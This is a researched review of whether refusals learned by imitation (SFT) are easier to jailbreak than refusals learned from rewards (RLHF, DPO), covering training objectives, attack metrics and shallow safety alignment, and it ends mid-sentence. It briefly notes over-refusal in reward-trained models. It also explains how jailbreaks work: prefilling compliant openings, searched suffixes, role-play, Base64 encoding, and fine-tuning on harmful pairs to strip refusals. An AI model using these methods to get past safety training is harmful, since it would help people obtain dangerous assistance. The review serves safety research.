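# Does refusal learned by imitation break more easily than refusal learned from rewards?

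## How refusals are trained and how their robustness is tested

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama-2-Chat to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a burglary or a weapon. There are two main training methods: the model either learns to reproduce written refusals or learns from scores or comparisons that mark some answers as better than others. Users who want the forbidden help look for ways around refusals, called jailbreaks. Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks work more easily on refusals learned by imitation than on those learned from scores.

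Training starts from a base model, a large neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues whatever text it gets and has no settled habit of refusing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the base and chat versions of two small open models on 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the chat version to 0%. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. Between the base and chat versions comes harmlessness training, also known as safety training, which teaches the model to refuse. It usually runs alongside training to be helpful, on the same network. The refusals it produces are quite uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers on this test with "I cannot"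 or "I apologize".

### Three training objectives

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower or raise a number, and the methods differ in what that number measures. Below, $x$ is the user's request, $y$ is an answer, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation. Somebody supplies a request with a good answer, and the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of that answer's tokens:

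$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model predicts each token of the demonstration from the request and the tokens before it. A token it gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training changes the model most where the demonstration differs from what the model would have written. The loss doesn't include bad answers or text the model wrote itself.

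Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the demonstration with a score. In the usual pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay it out, developers begin with SFT, then have people compare pairs of the model's answers, and fit a reward model $r_\phi$ to the comparisons. The fit assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards; a lead of 2 points corresponds to a preference 88% of the time. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximizes

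$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward of the model's own answers. The right-hand term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward strange text that the reward model can't score reliably. Because SFT comes first in this pipeline, comparing an "SFT model" with an "RLHF model" usually means comparing one stage of training with several.

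Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the best possible solution to the RLHF objective takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the trained and the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the request. In a comparison of two answers to one request the extra term cancels. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, that is, the log of its probability under the model in training minus the log of its probability under the starting model. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is then

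$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training widens the gap between the two log-ratios. Only the gap counts, so the loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected one drops faster.

Suppose a user asks for instructions on breaking into a house. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a labeller writes a short refusal and the model learns to predict it token by token. Qi and colleagues point out that people do not naturally write examples that begin to help and then refuse, so the model is never trained to refuse partway through a compliant answer.

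Under RLHF, the model might write four answers to the same request. Two refuse, one complies, and one opens with a warning and then complies. The reward model gives each whole answer a single score, and the update makes the refusals more probable and the other two less probable. After enough rounds, nearly every sample is a refusal, so compliant openings rarely appear and training has little left to correct in them. Qi and colleagues use this to argue that both methods mainly change the opening tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

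In DPO, each training example pairs a request with a refusal marked as better and a compliant answer marked as worse. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, the loss is about 0.69, and the pair's gradient is weighted at half its maximum. Once the gap between the log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, has grown to 2, that weight has fallen to 12% of the maximum. Unlike SFT, DPO includes every token of the compliant answer in the loss. Training makes the later tokens of that answer less probable, but it includes no examples of a response that begins to comply and then refuses.

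### Scores and sampling

SFT and RLHF differ in two ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. SFT gives the model text to imitate, while RLHF trains it on judgements of better and worse. They also differ in who wrote the training text. Researchers call the model a "policy", so training on text that the model has just produced is on-policy, and training on text from people, other models or a fixed file is off-policy. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) isolates this second difference in distillation experiments, where a student model learns from a teacher model, by varying only whether the student or the teacher generates the training text. Either kind of training can use either source of text, which gives four combinations.

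| | Off-policy: text from a fixed or outside source | On-policy: text the model has just written |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | SFT on written refusals | Rejection sampling; on-policy distillation |
| **Reward-based** | DPO and its relatives ORPO and KTO | PPO, GRPO |

PPO and GRPO are algorithms for the reinforcement-learning step of methods like RLHF. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model is then trained on the selected answers with ordinary SFT. The method is in the imitation row because it uses the SFT loss, though one could reasonably group it with the reward methods because a reward model selects the training data. On-policy distillation is another borderline case. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes it as having the student write and a stronger teacher grade every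 token. In the most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the loss at each position is the student's log-probability for the token it wrote minus the teacher's. If the student begins its reply to the burglary request with "Sure" and the teacher would have refused, the penalty applies to that word, whereas RLHF would give the whole answer one score. Thinking Machines runs the method on reinforcement-learning code, with the teacher's grades in place of rewards, but the student still learns to behave like its teacher.

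DPO causes the most confusion because it learns from comparisons, like RLHF, but usually from a fixed dataset, like SFT. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the answers in this dataset from the starting model, but note that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets. Even the model's own answers become less representative of what it would write as training changes it.

Training can be more or less on-policy. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares SFT on answers that the starting model wrote once, SFT on answers regenerated during training, and reinforcement learning, which uses fresh answers at every step. The sampling column is of interest partly because of exposure bias, the mismatch between training on perfect text and having to continue one's own imperfect text in use.

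The grid also leaves out whether a method explicitly pushes against certain answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call this push a "negative gradient" and sort methods partly by whether they include it. PPO and DPO do, while SFT and rejection sampling only make good answers more probable. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) has a grid with negative examples on one axis and sampling on the other. So when an RLHF model resists an attack better than an SFT model, there are at least three possible reasons: the score, the sampling, and the push against bad answers.

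### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a direct request. The tester sends harmful instructions unchanged and counts the harmful answers. Role-play and persuasion attacks present the same request with a fictional character, a professional pretext or an argument for answering. To find searched triggers, a program tries adding different token strings to the end of a request and keeps those that make a compliant opening more probable. These strings tend to look like gibberish, and the best-known version of the search needs access to the model's weights. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model and checks whether it still refuses. Iterative attackers, which are usually language models, rewrite the request after each refusal based on the target's last reply.

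Some tests are simple. Researchers may reword a request, using synonyms or a different tense or style while keeping its meaning. They may also translate it into another language, often one that is scarce in the training data. To test a held-out harm category, they leave one kind of harm, such as fraud, out of the refusal training and then ask the model about it.

Testing on a held-out category changes what the user wants, while every other test in this list changes how the user asks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, separates the two. It defines a hazard as the harm an answer might do and an attack as the method used to extract that answer, and testers can combine any attack with any hazard. A model can do well on one dimension and badly on the other, so calling it "robust" tells readers little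 unless they know which dimension the test varied.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and later research still uses them. One, which they call competing objectives, is that a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model should normally follow such a harmless-looking instruction, but once it has written the phrase, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. On 32 harmful prompts, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 22% of the time with this instruction and 6% of the time when a neutral greeting replaced the phrase, which suggests that the wording of the opening accounted for most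 of the effect.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining is far broader than safety training, so the model has abilities that no refusal example covered. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of harmful requests written in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, and 91% of its outputs were unclear, mostly because it could not read the request.

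Here, an input is out-of-distribution for safety when it lies outside the safety training data but within what the model learned in pretraining. A request in a code that the model cannot read lies outside both and does no harm. A more capable model can understand more kinds of input, so its safety training has more to cover. Wei and colleagues argue that scaling models up will not fix the problem unless safety training broadens to match.

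Translation, rewording and held-out harms mainly probe mismatched generalization, while role-play, persuasion and prefilling mainly exploit competing objectives. Triggers found by search probably do some of both, since they use text unlike anything in a refusal dataset to try to make the model start its reply by complying. Other papers have refined this scheme. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts failures by the domains of language that a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines combinations of attacks that a model can withstand one at a time.

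Both explanations could apply to either training method. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the RLHF objective, whose KL term rewards staying close to the starting model even during safety training. But an SFT dataset that mixes helpful answers with refusals contains a similar tension, and training on a narrow set of prompts leaves gaps whichever loss is used. *Jailbroken* tested commercial models whose mix of training methods was undisclosed, so its figures cannot separate the effects of one method from those of another.

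### Scoring an attack

The standard measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. An ASR needs a baseline, because some models answer harmful requests even without an attack. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy therefore report the rise in ASR when they add a trigger to the request.

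Maple and colleagues likewise sent each of 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, both plainly and under attack. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. The researchers had chosen prompts that at least two of twelve screening models answered unsafely, so the 11.08% is a poor estimate of the rate for harmful requests in general. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

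Attack success rates (ASRs) also depend on what counts as a harmful answer. Early studies searched the reply for stock refusal phrases and counted a success when they found none, so rambling or useless replies could count as successes. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published ASRs, and they give differing definitions of success as one cause. Success may mean that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt, or that it provided what was requested. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing judges overstated success compared with human raters, partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse.

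Most judges are now language models, and they disagree. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six of them on the same human-labelled answers from two datasets. The best, JADES, breaks each request into sub-questions and scores the answer on every one. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first dataset and 95.2% on the second, which leaves out plain refusals. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, agreed 85.5% of the time on the second dataset, and about a third of the answers it flagged as jailbreaks were not jailbreaks according to the human labels. JADES and the first dataset have the same creators, which may have favoured JADES there, but it also led on the second.

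Guard classifiers, which flag unsafe text without checking whether it fulfils the request, can be even less accurate. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that one such classifier inflated the apparent success of encoding and code attacks by 41–68%. Meade and colleagues used a guard classifier, Llama Guard, as their judge. Their attacks were triggers found by search, not encodings, so an error that large may not apply to their results.

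An inaccurate judge would do limited damage if it erred equally everywhere. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when it does not. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags and FPR the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Take two models that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If it flags 90% of successes and 30% of failures on one model, the measured ASR is 60%. With 76% and 16% on the other, it is 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. SFT and RLHF can leave models with different styles of refusing and different lengths of answer, so a gap of this sort could pass for an effect of the training method.

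The number of attempts matters at least as much. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 samples is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per request and its rival had one; the reported attack success rates were 89% and 31%. They also sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes sampling very random, and counted a prompt as a success if any answer was judged harmful. The success rate was 83% without any jailbreak. Many of the prompts were fairly innocent, which makes the 83% hard to interpret, but allowing 50 attempts raises the success rate either way.

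Average and worst-case scores can rank models differently. An average score is the share of all attempts that succeed. Under a worst-case score, a request counts as broken if any attack in the collection works on it, which better reflects an attacker who has time to try many. Averaged over all the variants that Wei and colleagues tried on their 32 prompts, including controls, GPT-4 gave harmful answers about 31% of the time and Claude v1.3 about 16%. When the attacker could pick whichever of 28 attacks worked on a given prompt, both models failed on all 32. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and nearly every role-play attack on it failed, which lowered its average without changing its worst-case score.

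## The view that reward-based training makes refusals harder to break

Meta began Llama-2-Chat's safety training with imitation. Annotators wrote prompts that might lead the model to answer unsafely, along with the safe answers it should give. After collecting a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched to RLHF. Its report on the model, *Llama 2* (2023), gives two reasons. The model was already writing safe answers that were often more detailed than the annotators' own, and RLHF might make it more robust to jailbreaks. Meta gave the second reason tentatively and supported it with a citation to earlier work rather than an experiment.

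### Why a score might teach more than an example

The language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) collected the arguments for reinforcement learning over imitation in an essay that partly follows a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. The most intuitive argument is that SFT makes the one refusal in a demonstration more probable and every other response less probable, including the many other good ways to refuse.

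A toy case makes the difference visible. Suppose the model has only three possible answers to the burglary request: "I can't help with that", "Sorry, no" and "Sure, here's how". The network gives each answer $j$ a raw score $z_j$, which it converts into a probability $p_j$. If the demonstration is answer $d$, one small SFT step changes the raw scores in proportion to

$$\mathbb{1}[j = d] - p_j$$

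where the first term is 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for the others. A basic reinforcement-learning step, leaving out the KL penalty, changes them on average in proportion to

$$p_j\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

where $r_j$ is the reward for answer $j$ and $\bar r$ is the model's average reward. Let refusals earn 1 and compliance 0.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change under SFT | Change under RL |
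|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" (the demonstration) | 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.12 |
| "Sorry, no" | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.09 |
| "Sure, here's how" | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.21 |

Step sizes depend on settings that differ between the methods, so only the signs and the ratios within a column matter. SFT pushes the second refusal down exactly as hard as compliance. The reward differs between the two, as it would for any other wording of a refusal or a compliant answer.

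Goldberg did not find this argument convincing, since supervised learning works well in practice, and gave more weight to an argument about negative feedback. In learning theory, a teacher who only shows correct examples can mislead a student by leaving out important ones. A student who can propose answers and hear which are wrong is much harder to mislead, as long as the teacher is truthful. In refusal training, if every harmful request in the training file happens to contain a word like "weapon" or "steal", a model could fit the file by learning to refuse either harmful requests or any request with those words. Under RLHF, if training includes a harmful request without those words, a model that learned the word rule will help with it and get a low score, which will correct the model.

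Supporters of the view can add that a reward model scores the whole answer, so it can penalize one that calls a request inappropriate and then fulfils it. Meta's testers found that some intermediate versions of Llama-2-Chat did this, but the latest versions no longer did. *Llama 2* does not show that RLHF caused the improvement, since Meta was also adding data from each round of testing.

Goldberg's main argument that reinforcement learning is necessary is mostly about honesty, and it transfers poorly to harmful requests. If a labeller writes the correct answer to a factual question and the model hasn't learned the fact, SFT teaches it to make things up. Nobody can avoid this by choosing the questions carefully, because nobody knows exactly which facts the model has learned. A reward can penalize invented answers and so teach the model to abstain. But whether a model should help with a burglary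 depends on the request and hardly at all on what the model has learned, so a labeller can write the right refusal without knowing anything about the model.

### The first large red-teaming comparison

The best early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 crowdworkers tried to get harmful answers out of chat models, a practice known as red teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which model they were talking to. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one.

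There were four kinds of model at each size. The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt, to make it behave like a chat assistant. The prompted model had 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In the rejection sampling system, the prompted model wrote 16 answers, a preference model (another name for a reward model) ranked them, and the worker saw the best two. The model was not trained on the selected answers. The RLHF model started as the prompted model and was trained to earn high scores from the same preference model.

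The researchers measured the attacks' success in two ways and got different results. When they used the preference model to score each conversation by its most harmful answer, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, and the other three kinds of model showed no trend. People usually cite this finding. But the workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and on that measure no kind of model showed a clear trend with size.

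Ganguli and colleagues point out that the preference-model score favours the RLHF models, which were trained to maximize it. The workers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are noisy. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was poor to fair (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

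More important for this view, rejection sampling did at least as well as RLHF at every size. Both used the same preference model, but only RLHF used reinforcement learning to change the language model's weights. So the study gives good evidence that scoring answers helps, but little evidence that reinforcement learning adds anything further. The researchers suspected that rejection sampling did so well partly because it chose evasive answers.

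The study also had no model trained on written refusals. The closest was the prompted model, because the researchers trained versions of it to behave as if the sample conversations were in the prompt when they were not. The prompted model was about as easy to attack as the plain model. But the sample conversations taught general good manners, so this result is weak evidence about SFT on a proper refusal dataset. Two years later, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of RLHF, noted that the literature still lacked a comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and SFT models scale. The study of searched triggers by Meade and colleagues, which covers 13 models, is closer to the comparison needed to test this view.

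### Evidence from summaries, card games and street navigation

Much of the confidence in reinforcement learning comes from experiments that did not involve refusals. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling, which also uses a reward model, in this case to choose among 16 answers from the SFT model. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. For instruction following, they took existing models built on LLaMA-7B and tested them on a varied public set of instructions and on a harder set in which each request had several steps. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

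RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or not. Kirk and colleagues also measured the generalization gap, which is how much a model's score fell between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The gap was about the same for all three methods on the news articles and on the varied instructions, although direct comparisons between the models' answers on the varied instructions moved about 3.5 percentage points in favour of RLHF. On the instructions with several steps, RLHF's score fell much less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as inputs become less familiar, but the evidence comes mainly from one dataset.

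If the pattern held for refusals, an RLHF model would answer fewer harmful requests overall than one trained by imitation, and its advantage would be largest on the most unfamiliar attacks. But the experiment measured how useful models were on unfamiliar inputs. A model that tries to follow confusing requests will score well, and the same tendency could make it easier to jailbreak.

The study also found that when each model summarized the same post 16 times, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. A stronger KL penalty did not restore the variety. This seems to conflict with the argument about wording, which holds that a reward leaves the model free to refuse in many ways. The toy case shows how both can be true. Both refusals are rewarded, but the more common one gains more from each step (0.12 against 0.09), so its lead tends to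 grow. If refusals also become less varied, an attacker may have fewer phrases to steer the model away from.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found a much larger difference between the methods. In their card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In their navigation task, the model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had text and image versions. For each comparison, SFT and RL started from the same copy of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some SFT, and used equal amounts of compute.

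| Task under the new rule | Before further training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The figures are success rates for the card game and single-step accuracy for navigation. RL improved performance under a rule the model had never trained on, while more SFT reduced performance in every case. In text navigation, SFT almost eliminated an ability the model already had.

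This experiment is weak evidence that SFT makes a model memorize example refusals while RL teaches it what refusals are for, which would make RL refusals harder to jailbreak. It differs from refusal training and jailbreaks in three ways. First, a program checked each answer against the rules, so the reward was always right, whereas a reward model for refusals has to judge harm and makes mistakes. Second, the prompt announced the new rule, whereas a jailbreak tries to hide the fact that the old rule still applies. Third, the model got several tries at each problem, with feedback after each one. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of tries in the text card game, the gain under the new rule was about 6 points with ten tries and only half a point with one. RLHF on refusals usually gives each answer a single score and no second try.

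The title is also stronger than later work supports. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle images and text. It looks for the cause of RL's advantage in the training data and proposes filtering that data to narrow the gap. It also notes that SFT on answers from a stronger model sometimes matches or beats RL.

### A comparison on safety itself

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested the claim on safety, though only for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The benefit of SFT depended heavily on the model and the dataset. SFT on the STAR-1 dataset raised the average safety score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. SFT on another dataset, SafeChain, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.73 to 0.49. RL gave the best average safety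 scores on the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B, and it also beat SFT on Granite.

When both methods used the STAR-1 prompts, however, RL's lead over SFT was modest. On that benchmark, RL scored 0.78 to SFT's 0.76 with the DeepSeek model and 0.81 to 0.78 with Qwen3-8B. On a second benchmark, which measures refusals, RL led by 0.07 with both models. The very poor SFT results came from other datasets. Jia and colleagues also give an explanation for the weak result on Granite that doesn't involve rewards: DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 answers, so they suit models derived from it. RL avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own answers, which supports on-policy sampling as much as it supports scoring. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tried no targeted attacks, so the results show steadier gains in safety but not whether RL makes models more resistant to jailbreaks.

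### Problems with the argument

A reward model is also a trained network, so it too can fail on unfamiliar prompts. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), SFT depends on what its dataset covers, while RLHF optimizes whatever the reward model scores highly, which may not be what people value. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that the generalization error of an RLHF model shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data, so four times the data halves the bound. But the proof assumes a simple linear reward model and training data that adequately cover the relevant features. Attackers can look for cases where the second assumption fails by trying prompts unlike anything in the training data.

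Defenders can reply that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Kirk and colleagues make this point about toxic text, which is probably easier to spot than to avoid producing. Their reward model for summaries held up well, picking the summary that people preferred 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles, where people also agree less with each other. For refusals, defenders can add that instructions for building a weapon look much the same even when a strange prompt disguises the request. Developers can also show the reward model the undisguised request.

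This reply holds only during training. Once an RLHF model is in use, it has to recognize the disguised request without the reward model. Best-of-16 sampling uses the reward model for every answer, which may be part of why it did so well in Anthropic's study. RLHF also depends on its training prompts as much as SFT does. The model that learned to refuse certain words will keep that bad rule if every harmful training prompt contains those words.

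RLHF does have a practical advantage, because its prompts don't need written answers, so developers can use many more of them. Meta reused its annotators' adversarial prompts this way and compared two versions of Llama-2-Chat, one with those prompts in its RLHF stage and one without. The prompts made very unsafe answers rarer without reducing helpfulness, as scored by Meta's own reward models. Both versions had gone through RLHF, so the result supports using harder training prompts but doesn't show that RLHF makes better use of them than another method would. Developers also can't collect every kind of prompt in advance. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* found that the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with RL, rose from 14.3% with a single technique to 71.4% with several combined, though the paper tested no SFT model for comparison.

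Another problem is that RL can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. In the formula for the RL step, the change is multiplied by $p_j$, so it is zero for an answer that the model never writes. If the model refuses a disguised request 1% of the time and writes four answers to it in training, the chance that at least one is a refusal is about 4%; with 16 answers it is about 15%. When all the answers comply and get the same score, the step is zero. Goldberg raised this difficulty for "I don't know" answers and suggested starting with some supervised training, so that the model produces them often enough to be rewarded.

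That is also what most developers do with refusals, and it answers the objection for ordinary requests. But it means that the refusals RLHF strengthens began as imitations. Chu and colleagues found that RL on their base model failed completely without a round of SFT first, because the model's rambling answers produced no useful reward signal. They also found that RL could not restore performance under the new rule after too much SFT. If refusals behave similarly, an RLHF model could retain a narrow habit of refusing that it learned during SFT.

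*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* goes further and argues that RL only shifts probability among behaviours the model already has, leaving its ability to produce harmful text intact. This may well be right, but it doesn't favour imitation, because SFT on refusals also makes harmful answers less probable without removing the knowledge behind them.

A reward for harmlessness can also push a model to refuse too much. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that a model can be harmless by being useless, so they also trained their preference model on helpfulness. Meta found that wrongful refusals became more common as it added safety data, although they stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary requests. They were much more frequent on 210 harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Over-refusal can distort a comparison between training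 methods, because a model that refuses anything suspicious will have a low attack success rate without being any better at recognizing harm. Testers therefore need to report error rates on both harmful and harmless requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, whose post-training includes a stage of safety RL, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

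## The view that both methods change only the first few tokens

The choice between imitation and rewards would matter less if both methods mainly taught a model how to begin its answers. Qi and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happens. They call safety training shallow when it changes the base model's token probabilities mainly at the first few positions of the answer, just enough to start a refusal. The rest of the refusal needs little training, because a model trained on ordinary text will tend to follow "I cannot" with more refusal. A model with shallow safety training handles direct requests well, because it generates the opening itself, but it has learned little about how to respond after a different opening.

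### How deep the changes go

The idea came from how uniformly the chat models began their answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat nearly always used one of two stock phrases, and the chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues tested how much safety such phrases provide by themselves. They started the base models' answers with these phrases and let the models, which had no safety training, write the rest. The table shows how often each base model then gave a harmful answer to the 330 test instructions.

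| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Five words made the Llama base model almost as safe as its chat version. With the same five words, the Gemma base model gave harmful answers less often than its chat version, which gave them 2.1% of the time. Training could therefore make either model look safe just by making these words likely.

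To check whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared the base and chat models token by token. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. At each position in each answer, they gave both models the text so far and measured how much their predictions differed:

$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

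Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 70%, "I" 10% and a third token 20%, while the chat model gives them 1%, 98% and 1%. The divergence is then about 2.2. It would be zero if both models made identical predictions. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

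Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers. When the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1%. It rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first five tokens accounted for most of the increase, as one would expect if the training were shallow.

But the curve levels off well short of 100%. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions without prefilling, and prefilling would probably raise that figure. So the chat model seems to keep some tendency to refuse even 40 tokens into a harmful answer. The comparison is rough, because the judge counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, and some lower-scoring answers may have been weak attempts to comply. Still, it suggests that the training was mostly, but not entirely, shallow.

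Qi and colleagues also tried to remove the refusals by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first tokens. The researchers then repeated the attack with a training objective that held the first five tokens close to their original probabilities and constrained later tokens much less. The final ASR was 4.6%, against 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is better evidence than the KL curves because here they intervened on the opening tokens and most of the refusals survived, whereas the curves show only where two finished models differ.

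The same idea may explain why searched triggers and repeated sampling work, since both can get a model past its usual opening. Qi and colleagues do not claim that shallow training explains every weakness, and one of their results suggests that it doesn't. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse partway through harmful answers, prefilling almost stopped working, but searched triggers still succeeded on 18.4% of the test instructions, down from 36.5%.

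### What the chat models had in common

Llama-2-Chat and the chat version of Gemma had both gone through RLHF, so the main evidence for shallow safety training comes from models that had reward-based training. After RLHF, five tokens could still turn Llama-2-Chat toward compliance in two cases out of five. This counts against the idea that rewards give a model a general understanding of what to refuse.

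The evidence doesn't show that SFT alone would have done as badly or worse, because Qi and colleagues had no SFT-only version of either model to measure. They argue that the claim applies to both methods because the written refusals used in SFT start at the beginning of the answer, and a model in RLHF soon stops writing the compliant openings that could be penalized.

More demonstrations of the same kind would not fill the gap in SFT. RLHF has a small advantage here, since early in training the model may still write some compliant answers and learn from their low scores. But RLHF usually starts from an SFT model that already refuses most direct requests, so it may write few such answers even then. Qi and colleagues note the connection to exploration, the problem of getting a reinforcement learner to try actions it would normally avoid, but leave it for later work.

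### Why rewards might act only on the opening

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical version of the argument about rewards. Young assumes a function that assigns every complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1, and training that minimizes

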